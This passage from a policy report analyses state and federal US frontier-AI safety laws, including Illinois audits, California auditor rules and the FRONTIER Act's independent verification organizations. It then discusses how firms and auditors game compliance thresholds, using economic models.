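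The developer must still comply with its framework, so an uncorrected deviation remains unlawful, but the law sets no deadline for correcting it. The developer could also resolve the finding by rewriting the framework. For example, if the auditor reports that the safety committee met late for 12 models, the developer could reduce the framework's five-day requirement to one day, publish a justification and comply from then on.

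One can argue that publicity and the Attorney General are enough to make developers correct failures. A large AI developer depends on customers, investors and employees who may take a published safety failure seriously, and the report must include its explanation. A developer that leaves a failure uncorrected also risks a penalty of up to $3 million for a later violation. Officials in California and New York can read the report too. Both states penalise developers that break their own frameworks, and a company is likely to publish one framework for all three states, so a single deviation found in Illinois could bring a first penalty of up to $1 million in each. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028. The Act does not require them to publish the results, so a company that wants a clean first report can correct its problems privately.

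A formal remediation duty also has drawbacks. Officials may accept a plan as proof of correction, as some did with nursing homes, and binding recommendations would give a private auditor the same excessive power that auditors have in the EU's platform audits. Without such a duty, the Attorney General could still negotiate a correction plan with deadlines when settling a case, much as OSHA did with BP.

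But these pressures may be too weak to prevent the failures that matter most. The maximum penalty for a later violation is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies, and a smaller share for every other large developer. A safeguard that delays a profitable release could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine for model providers is at least 3 per cent of turnover.

Redactions also limit publicity. If an auditor finds that thieves could copy a model's parameters, the developer has good reason to remove the details, and readers may not learn enough to press for a correction. The Attorney General may receive the same redacted text and would have to investigate further before suing. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents could supply some of the missing information, because the Act protects them if they report violations, but they would have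 to know that the company had not fixed the problem and be willing to come forward.

Past experience supports the sceptics more. The number of failing US federal agencies stayed almost unchanged over five years of yearly public reports on their accounting systems, even though those agencies had to write plans. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies face commercial pressures that agencies do not. Audit findings alone also failed to get overdue safety work done at Texas City, though publishing them might have put more pressure on BP's managers. Requiring a developer to publish a response to each recommendation, with a date for any correction, would add little burden and would at least show whether the developer intended to act.

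### Why California and New York have no audit

California adopted the same basic framework duty before Illinois did. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework on the same ten topics, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an audit and relies mainly on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The legislature found that greater transparency "can also advance accountability".

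Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

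Those amendments (New York State Senate, 2026) require a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which is slightly more demanding than Illinois's wording. The penalties match those in Illinois. A new office within New York's financial regulator can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps make developers publish more about how they follow their frameworks, but its power over reporting probably does not extend to ordering an audit.

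*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party scrutiny of developers, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's lawmakers added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. The final laws require developers only to describe or disclose their use of third parties. A Michigan bill would make outside scrutiny compulsory, but CSIS does not consider it close to approval.

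These laws followed SB 1047, a more ambitious California bill by Scott Wiener, the senator who also wrote SB 53. It would have placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong objections from the industry. He then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. Debates over these bills often use "third-party review" to cover both tests, which measure what a model can do, and audits, which check whether a company keeps its promises.

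Three states require developers to comply with their own frameworks, but only Illinois requires an annual check by someone outside the company. In the other two, a prosecutor will usually learn of a violation from an incident, an employee or the company's documents. New York is in the weakest position because its frontier law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Illinois audits may therefore become the main regular source of evidence for all three states.

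Each of the three laws lets developers meet some or all of its duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. Only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Those audits must cover risk assessment and incident reporting, although the audit in Illinois's own law does not have to cover incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with a similar audit clause, would override state laws like Illinois's.

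### California's new rules for auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the people who check AI systems. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire them.

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name for licensed bodies with a larger role. The enacted text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for the designation by 1 January 2028, and procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has conflicts of interest. Each organisation must then report annually on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

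An earlier version of the bill covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted definition of an audit covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Developers still have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

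AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls needed for an AI system to comply with state law without registering with the same agency. The text of CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) fills several gaps that Illinois left open:

- an auditor may not evaluate systems or controls that it helped to design or run;
- nobody working on an audit may seek a job with the audited company while it is under way;
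- nobody may audit work for which they were materially responsible as the company's employee in the previous 12 months;
- the report must disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access.

California-licensed accountants and accounting firms can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, but it first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

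An audit report under California's AB 1405 must also describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. Illinois calls for recommendations only for material deviations, so a California report could list more problems for the company to fix. But AB 1405 regulates the auditor and does not require the audited company to adopt those measures.

Registration under AB 1405 may affect Illinois audits too. The bill appears to mean California law when it refers to "state law", but a developer will use many of the same controls to comply with its framework in both states. If one auditor covers both, the laws could conflict, because California makes auditors keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or keeping materials. The developer would have to relax its restrictions, or the auditor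 would have to find another way to document its work.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, described the two California laws as a first step towards audit requirements, according to MLex (2026). If California later requires audits, it will already have a register of auditors and rules on their independence. Illinois's first audits are due to begin a year before California's auditor registration becomes compulsory.

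## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to respond within 14 days when an outside assessor recommends a correction. Illinois's audit law requires no response. As introduced, though, the federal bill does not clearly require developers to make the correction.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. By December neither chamber had passed it, and Trahan was rewriting it.

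The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the pair released on 4 June. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they split the draft into separate bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. The draft would have required licensed auditors to check every six months whether developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue complied with their own safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). H.R. 9925 treats whether developers comply with their plans and whether those plans are good enough as separate questions.

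### A compliance audit and an adequacy assessment

The bill uses the same basic threshold as Illinois, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

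These tiers include some firms that Illinois leaves out. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and spends heavily on training is too small for the Illinois audit but would count as large under the bill. A laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from both audits, however much it spent. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

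| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Who does the work | An outside auditor, who needs no licence | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| The question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? |
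| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Response required | None | Within 14 days |

The audit and the assessment can give opposite results. A developer that promises little and keeps its promises would pass the audit but could fail the assessment. The reverse could happen if a developer skips a promised test on a model too weak to do serious harm.

The audit clause closely follows Illinois's. Both require a report on material deviations, but neither requires anyone to respond to it. The federal clause is narrower, because the auditor checks only the framework and not the developer's related reports to the government. But developers would have less freedom over what goes into the framework, since the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

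The penalties also differ. A developer must "comply with" its framework, without the word "substantially", and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If a developer promised to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, then left the test undone for 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary by a privacy professionals' association, said that the same daily penalty in the June draft "would vastly expand the liability caps" in state laws.

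The bill does not explain when a violation continues. A failure to run a test plausibly continues until someone runs it, while a violation for a late committee meeting ends once the committee meets. If courts agree, the daily penalty would give developers a strong reason to correct deviations while they still can, even though the audit clause requires no remediation plan. As in Illinois, a developer could also end a violation by rewriting the framework, provided the new version met the federal minimum.

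Federal officials might also see more of the audit report than Illinois officials do. One clause of the Act gives them a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary the full version of any publication they redact.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's assessment depends on the bill's definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The natural way to apply this test is to multiply the size of each possible benefit and catastrophe by its probability, then compare the total for benefits with the total for catastrophes.

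Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. The result therefore depends on whether the IVO can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance of something that has never happened. The bill also gives no method for comparing deaths with money.

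Weighing benefits has a reasonable purpose. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk would ban every model that carried any, and a fixed limit would treat a model that speeds up medical research the same as one that writes advertisements. But the developer is likely to know most about the expected benefits and has a strong incentive to forecast large ones. The definition also does not account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

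A more serious weakness is that the test compares only totals. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the 1 per cent chance in the example, removing $5 billion of expected harm. The safeguard is worth buying, but the model passes without it. The bill directs the IVO to report corrections "necessary to achieve acceptable levels", and this safeguard isn't necessary for that. The test therefore lets developers of more valuable models leave more avoidable risk in place.

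Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate. This lets methods improve without a new law. However, two IVOs could disagree about whether the same model passed, which is the problem US agencies and their auditors had with OMB's definitions.

### The corrective-action timetable

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that users can easily get around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It recommends better safeguards and, until they are ready, tighter limits on who can use the model. The bill would then set these deadlines:

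| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the assessment |
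| 1 September | The IVO completes its next assessment report |

If the IVO learns in the meantime that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, or that a statement in the developer's post-assessment report is no longer accurate, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. So if a developer quietly dropped a plan described in its post-assessment report, the IVO might have to report the change before September. The developer then has seven days to respond to the supplemental report, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary must receive both within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report.

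The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example to check whether a developer has carried out corrections. Such a check would provide the verification missing at the nursing homes whose state agencies accepted a plan as proof of correction. The order can go to any licensed IVO, apparently including one that did not do the original work.

These deadlines are short, but they apply only to reports and responses. The bill sets no date by which the developer must install the new safeguards or limit access. If the developer replied on 15 March that it would improve the safeguards "next year", it would meet the deadline. The IVO could then call the response inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know that by the end of the month.

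The public would know less, because the developer must publish the assessment, with redactions, but not its reply or the IVO's opinion of the reply. The bill does not guarantee even the Under Secretary a copy of the reply to a regular report, because its list of contents for the post-assessment report omits the reply. The Under Secretary could fix this by regulation.

### Is there a duty to remediate?

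Some phrases in the bill suggest that developers must act on the recommendations. The written reply must describe actions "to implement the corrective actions recommended", which implies that the developer will implement them. Another sentence applies the section's "corrective action obligations" to risks from a developer's internal use of its models. An applicant for an IVO licence must also explain how it will prescribe corrections and assess whether developers carry them out.

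But no sentence in the bill requires a developer to carry them out, and the penalty clause points the same way. It allows up to $1 million a day for breaches of seven listed subsections, and for a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report. Six of the seven cover:

- hiring an IVO;
- giving it access;
- responding to and reporting on its assessments;
- obtaining ad hoc assessments;
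- responding to supplemental reports;
- publishing the results.

A developer could do all of this on time and honestly without correcting anything. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the section, but an injunction can enforce only the duties that the section contains.

The seventh subsection lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and imposes no duties on developers. The drafters may have meant the eighth, which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years. Under the penalty clause as written, a developer would face no fine for destroying those records or for refusing to show the Under Secretary an unredacted assessment.

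Regulations might create the missing duty, because the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If "corrective action" means action by developers, the Under Secretary could make some recommendations compulsory. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs hold licences. A developer would therefore have a good case that it refers to corrections by an IVO that has done poor work.

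Another possible route is for the Under Secretary, who sets the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, to try to require each very large developer to promise in its framework to carry out an IVO's recommendations by agreed dates. The developer would have to keep that promise or face daily penalties, and the annual auditor would check whether it had. The bill does not mention such a requirement, so a developer might challenge it as going beyond the topics that Congress listed.

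As introduced, the bill creates a duty to respond, much like the EU's rule for online platforms. It improves on that rule by requiring the assessor to say whether the response is good enough. It is weaker than the rules for US federal agencies and defence contractors, whose remediation plans must lead to compliance by a deadline.

The objection that binding recommendations would give a private firm too much power in the EU's platform audits also applies to IVOs. Congress could address this by letting the Under Secretary order a correction after hearing from both sides. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but similarly asked for "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that the government could push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

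### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce has the clearest power to compel a correction, and could by order suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If a correction could remove the imminent risk, the order must describe that correction. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

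The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to cure the problem. Suppose the order takes effect on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing and, if it waits until then, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order based on written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at the time. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation is wilful, up to ten years in prison.

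How much this adds to the corrective-action timetable depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers any such risk that exists today, so the Secretary could act much earlier than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" would allow. Under the ordinary meaning, a developer's model could fail the adequacy test for years, with one unfavourable IVO report after another, without being about to cause a disaster.

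A court might well reject that reading, because it would leave the word "imminent" with almost no effect. The Secretary may also hesitate to use so severe a power, as officials did with nursing homes, because suspending a widely used model would disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong. But the bill allows narrower restrictions, such as those on particular users or uses, which should make the power easier to use.

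The Act also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised orders, but a slow or reluctant Secretary could leave the federal government unable to respond.

### What an IVO stands to lose

A very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to please the developer. The bill copies Illinois's independence rules for compliance auditors but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to regulation. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that criticizes it, as X did with its auditor in the EU.

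The main pressure in the other direction is that the IVO can lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the failure in a report, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

This exception protects IVOs from losing their licences when a client refuses to follow their recommendations, and it rewards candour. But it also encourages IVOs to make recommendations just to protect themselves. An IVO that lists every conceivable weakness has a better defence if one of them later matters, while the developer is left with the work of addressing them all. In a report with 200 recommendations, the three that matter might be hard to find, and a developer free to choose among them could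 start with the easiest.

The exception gives an IVO little reason to insist that the developer make a correction, because once the IVO has recommended an adequate one, its licence is fairly safe even if the developer ignores the advice. However, the IVO cannot approve whatever the developer offers. A careless opinion on the developer's response could count as a deficiency in the IVO's own work, and the exception would then not apply.

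Deciding when to revoke a licence would be hard too. A catastrophe would not prove that an IVO had judged badly, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster can pass the benefits test and then cause one. A bad judgement may also go unnoticed for years if nothing goes wrong. The Under Secretary could have another IVO repeat the assessment, but the two might disagree about probabilities that nobody can measure.

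Revocation is also severe, and the bill provides no fine for an IVO's poor work or even for a knowing misrepresentation in its reports. If only three IVOs held licences, revoking one licence could leave some developers without an assessor. A small market could also delay the scheme, because developers need not hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that licence. It does require GAO to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry.

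Lawsuits would put almost no additional pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly ignored a flaw and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the property's owners could not sue the IVO.

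The immunity, which does not cover the developer, makes it possible for small, specialised firms to take on the work, since a single catastrophe could otherwise ruin them and insurers might refuse to cover them. The bill could have achieved this with a narrower immunity, by capping an IVO's liability or still allowing claims for wilful damage to property. The immunity also makes the quality of assessments depend heavily on how closely the Under Secretary supervises IVOs.

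### State laws and the November rewrite

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Illinois could still argue that duties already in its law when Congress acts are not "new".

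If that argument failed, some developers might face no audit at all. The ban protects AI developers of every size, including a company with $600 million in revenue that spends too little on AI to count as large under the bill. There could also be a temporary gap, because the bill sets no separate start date for its preemption clause. The clause would normally take effect on enactment, a year before federal law required developers to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

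Preemption drew more opposition than the audits did. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, was still objecting to the three-year limit in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". H.R. 9925 dropped the time limit, so its narrower preemption would be permanent.

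The bill still won over some people who had doubted the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* release. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The MORSECORP case supports the second objection, since an employee there exposed a false score that outsiders could not easily have checked. An IVO may see more than most outsiders, but it depends largely on what the developer shows it.

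On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but preserve those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. This would be difficult to decide for Illinois, whose audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal one but whose penalties are far lower. A court could keep the Illinois audit if it compared the laws clause by clause, but might not if it compared them as a whole.

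The rewrite would also add disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of developing new AI, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would expand incident reporting as well. Neither account mentions a change to the corrective-action timetable or a new duty to carry out an IVO's recommendations. Trahan had not released the full text at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

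Floor preemption could lose the bill some support. Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the original bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants a single national standard, but a federal floor would let states keep adding requirements. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, who spoke on the same December panel as Schruers, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. A federal law that did so would give states less reason to add their own protections, but it would need to go further than the introduced text, at least on whistleblowers.

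Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, and said in September that the AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. Trahan may instead advance her version without him, because he had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses, so she would have to reintroduce her version. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

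## How thresholds are set and gamed

The table sets the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, beside the seven other regimes.

| Regime | What counts | Where the line lies | Who decides | Deadline after a failure | Who verifies | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies' accounts | Systems, against three sets of requirements | "Comply substantially", which OMB interprets | The agency head, after an auditor reports | Three years, or longer if OMB agrees | The next year's auditor | Reports to Congress |
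| Nursing homes | Harm that each deficiency did or could do | Potential for more than minimal harm | State or federal inspectors | Three months before payment for new residents stops, six before termination | The state agency | Fines, lost payments, termination |
| Police decrees | How often officers follow each rule | Often 95 per cent, usually for a year or two | A judge, relying on a monitor | None | The monitor | Longer supervision |
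| Refineries | Every finding of a safety audit | No tolerated shortfall | The operator, unless OSHA inspects | "Promptly" | The operator | Fines, charged daily if a cited violation remains |
| Defence contractors | Points for 110 requirements | 88 points, with almost no major gaps | The contractor or an assessor it hires | 180 days | Whoever made the first assessment | No new contracts at that level |
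| EU platforms | Each legal duty, partly by the platform's own benchmarks | The auditor's materiality threshold | An auditor the platform hires | One month to reply | The next year's auditor | Publicity; fines if the Commission proves a breach |
| Illinois AI law | The developer's own framework and related duties | "Substantially complied", undefined | An auditor the developer hires | None | Nobody in particular | Publicity; penalties if the state sues |
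| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The framework, and for the largest developers its adequacy | "Substantially complied"; benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | An auditor or IVO the developer hires | 14 days to reply to the IVO | The IVO, in its next report | Daily penalties for breaking the framework; emergency orders |

Some of these tests measure the share of cases that fail, while others find noncompliance after a single serious failure. A police force can pass a paragraph of its consent decree despite a few grave failures if its overall failure rate is low enough, but a nursing home fails if it has one dangerous deficiency. The Pentagon uses both methods. Percentage thresholds work best for conduct that recurs often and does limited harm each time.

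Only the regimes for agencies, nursing homes and defence contractors set a fixed period for returning to compliance. A legislature that cannot predict how long repairs will take has reason to avoid a single deadline, but it could still require each body to commit to its own.

In six of the eight regimes, the body being tested makes the first decision on compliance itself or hires the person who does. The exceptions are nursing homes, where public inspectors decide, and police forces, where a judge does. Evidence from India and Australia suggests that who decides affects gaming at least as much as the wording of the threshold does.

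### Precise lines and vague lines

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as "test the fire alarm every month", and standards, such as "keep the fire alarm in reliable working order". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the difference by timing. The legislature or agency decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge, inspector or auditor decides what a standard requires afterwards.

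Rules usually cost more to write than standards because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but they cost less to apply because every firm and auditor doesn't have to work it out again. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when many organizations face the same question. The Pentagon's points system fits this reasoning because it covers many contractors with similar computer networks. Illinois's audit law covers few developers, and their technology changes quickly, so the cost of writing a rule is a better excuse for leaving "substantially complied" undefined there than it would be for the Pentagon.

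In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how precise a law is from when its content is settled. A rule settled in advance can be as simple as a 95 per cent pass mark or as detailed as 110 weighted requirements. An agency can therefore announce the threshold without writing hundreds of requirements.

When a threshold is precise, a firm can stay on the right side of it while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls this "creative compliance". Suppose a company must include in its accounts the debts of any business in which it owns more than half the shares. It sets up a business, keeps exactly half the shares, controls the business through a contract and leaves the debts out. The accounts mislead investors, but the company has obeyed the rule. This differs from inflating a cybersecurity score, because everything the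 company reports is true.

The legislature could add a rule about control through contracts, but the company's lawyers could then look for a gap in that rule. A standard such as "include the debts of any business you control in practice" is harder to avoid, because the company cannot be sure in advance that its arrangement will work.

Firms tend to interpret a vague threshold in their own favour, as Meta did when it defined "frequently". A regulator may also prefer a convenient reading, as OMB had reason to when it redefined substantial compliance. These readings can become normal practice if nobody with authority rejects them.

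According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on the economics of legal uncertainty, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. One plausible reason is that advisers learn which aggressive readings of the law have gone unpunished and recommend them to other clients. The article suggests that a regulator can counter this trend by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous.

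Stopping creative compliance with a precise rule requires amending the rule, whereas a judge or regulator can reject a self-serving reading of a vague standard in the first case that comes up. A vague threshold therefore needs an active and independent interpreter. Without one, a firm can keep its favourable reading for years, and a precise rule would probably be better even if some firms found ways around it.

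### How hard a firm tries when the result is uncertain

A firm may not know in advance whether it will pass, either because the threshold is vague or because the auditor measures imperfectly. Police audits based on samples, for example, measure imperfectly.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed how firms respond to such uncertainty in a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found two opposing effects. A firm that complies poorly might escape punishment, which gives it less reason to comply. But extra compliance also lowers the firm's chance of punishment, which can make it worthwhile to do more than the law requires.

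A simplified version of their model shows when each effect wins. The firm chooses a level of effort, x, to minimise its total expected cost:

c(x) + F × (probability of failing)

Here c(x) is the cost of the effort and F is the penalty for failing. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, the threshold is 100 units and the penalty is 200. The auditor's measurement equals the firm's true effort plus an error, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The total becomes:

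x + 200 × Φ((100 − x) / σ)

The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the audit error, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Above the threshold, the firm should keep adding effort as long as one more unit cuts its chance of failing by at least half a percentage point, which lowers the expected cost of a 200 penalty by at least 1. It must then compare the result with doing nothing.

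| Standard deviation of audit error | Best effort | Chance of failing | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 112 | 1% | 114 |
| 30 | 142 | 8% | 158 |
| 100 | 0 | 84% | 168 |

The firm does exactly what the law requires if the audit is perfect, and more if the audit has a small or moderate error, to protect itself against an unlucky result. When the standard deviation of the error is 100, another unit of effort cuts the chance of failing by at most 0.4 percentage points. That reduction is worth at most 0.8, less than the unit costs, so the firm makes no effort and has a 16 per cent chance of passing. If it made the required effort of 100, it would still fail half the time, and its total expected cost would be 200.

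Firms switch abruptly from extra effort to none. In this example, the best level of effort peaks at about 148 when the standard deviation is 48 and is still about 145 when the standard deviation reaches 60, but it drops to zero just beyond that. A regulator who sees firms exceeding a vague standard should not assume that a vaguer one would be harmless.

The example assumes that the firm cares only about its expected cost and knows how large the auditor's errors tend to be. It also assumes that there is only one audit, that the penalty is the same however badly the firm fails, and that the firm can improve its result only through real effort. A firm that feared bad publicity more than the fine would try harder than the table shows.

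Calfee and Craswell discuss correcting the firm's incentives by changing the penalty or moving the threshold. With a standard deviation of 100, doubling the penalty to 400 raises the effort level that is best for the firm from zero to about 197, almost twice what the law requires. A large fine combined with an unreliable audit could therefore make firms spend heavily on precautions that do little good.

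If the standard deviation is 30 and the legislature wants an effort of 100, it could instead set the official threshold at 58. The firm would add 42 units as a safety margin and reach 100. A lenient threshold can therefore produce full compliance if the penalty for missing it is large and the audit is moderately noisy, which is a reason to favor tolerant thresholds even without sympathy for the firm. But if auditors became more accurate, the adjustment could backfire because firms would reduce their effort towards 58. Calfee and Craswell also warn that very little is known about how changing an official standard affects courts' decisions.

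Whether firms overcomply depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its size. In their model, a penalty that starts at zero and grows with the size of the violation never causes overcompliance, because a firm that narrowly fails loses almost nothing. A penalty that jumps at the threshold, such as a defence contractor's loss of eligibility, gives firms a reason to clear the threshold by a margin. An AI developer in Illinois has less reason to do so, because the penalty for a minor breach would probably be small.

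The last column of the table helps explain why some companies ask for clearer law. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater legal uncertainty may change a firm's effort only slightly but directly increases the risk that a regulator will disapprove of its conduct. Large corporations therefore lobby for clearer rules and sometimes accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. A CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) summary of the paper adds that uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to act against larger violations. So a company that asks for a precise threshold is not necessarily planning to exploit it.

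### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

The example did not let the firm improve its result by finding a lenient auditor. With a standard deviation of 30, the firm's total expected cost is 158. It would pay up to that amount for a guaranteed pass that required no effort, so an auditor could attract customers by offering one for less.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether those auditors reported truthfully in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

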